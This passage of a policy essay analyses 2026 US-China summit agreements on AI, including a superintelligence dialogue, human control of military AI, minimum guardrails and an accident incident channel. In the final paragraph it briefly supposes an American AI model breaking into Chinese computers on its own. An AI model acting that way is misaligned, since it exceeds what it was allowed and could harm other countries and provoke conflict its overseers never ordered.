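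The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The dialogue covers both risks and benefits, so the two countries could eventually use it to negotiate shared benefits.

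The two governments described the November meeting in Shenzhen somewhat differently. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the US government said both leaders believed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but that neither side explained how this would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the joint guardrails Trump announced would be "minimum" ones, and that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

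Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's Russian-language report presents the call to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control as Xi's, not as a joint commitment. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

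By Patell and Guest's standards, these agreements are little evidence of the leader's intentions, because a leader that planned to dominate its rivals could have made them too. Regular meetings still help somewhat, because each government can learn whether the other believes its assurances and can repeat them when new officials take office. But the new American chip controls may influence Beijing more than anything Trump said in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

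The incident channel is probably the most useful result, though it deals more with accidents than with ambitions. If an American model broke into Chinese computers by itself, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a channel works only if both governments use it in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.
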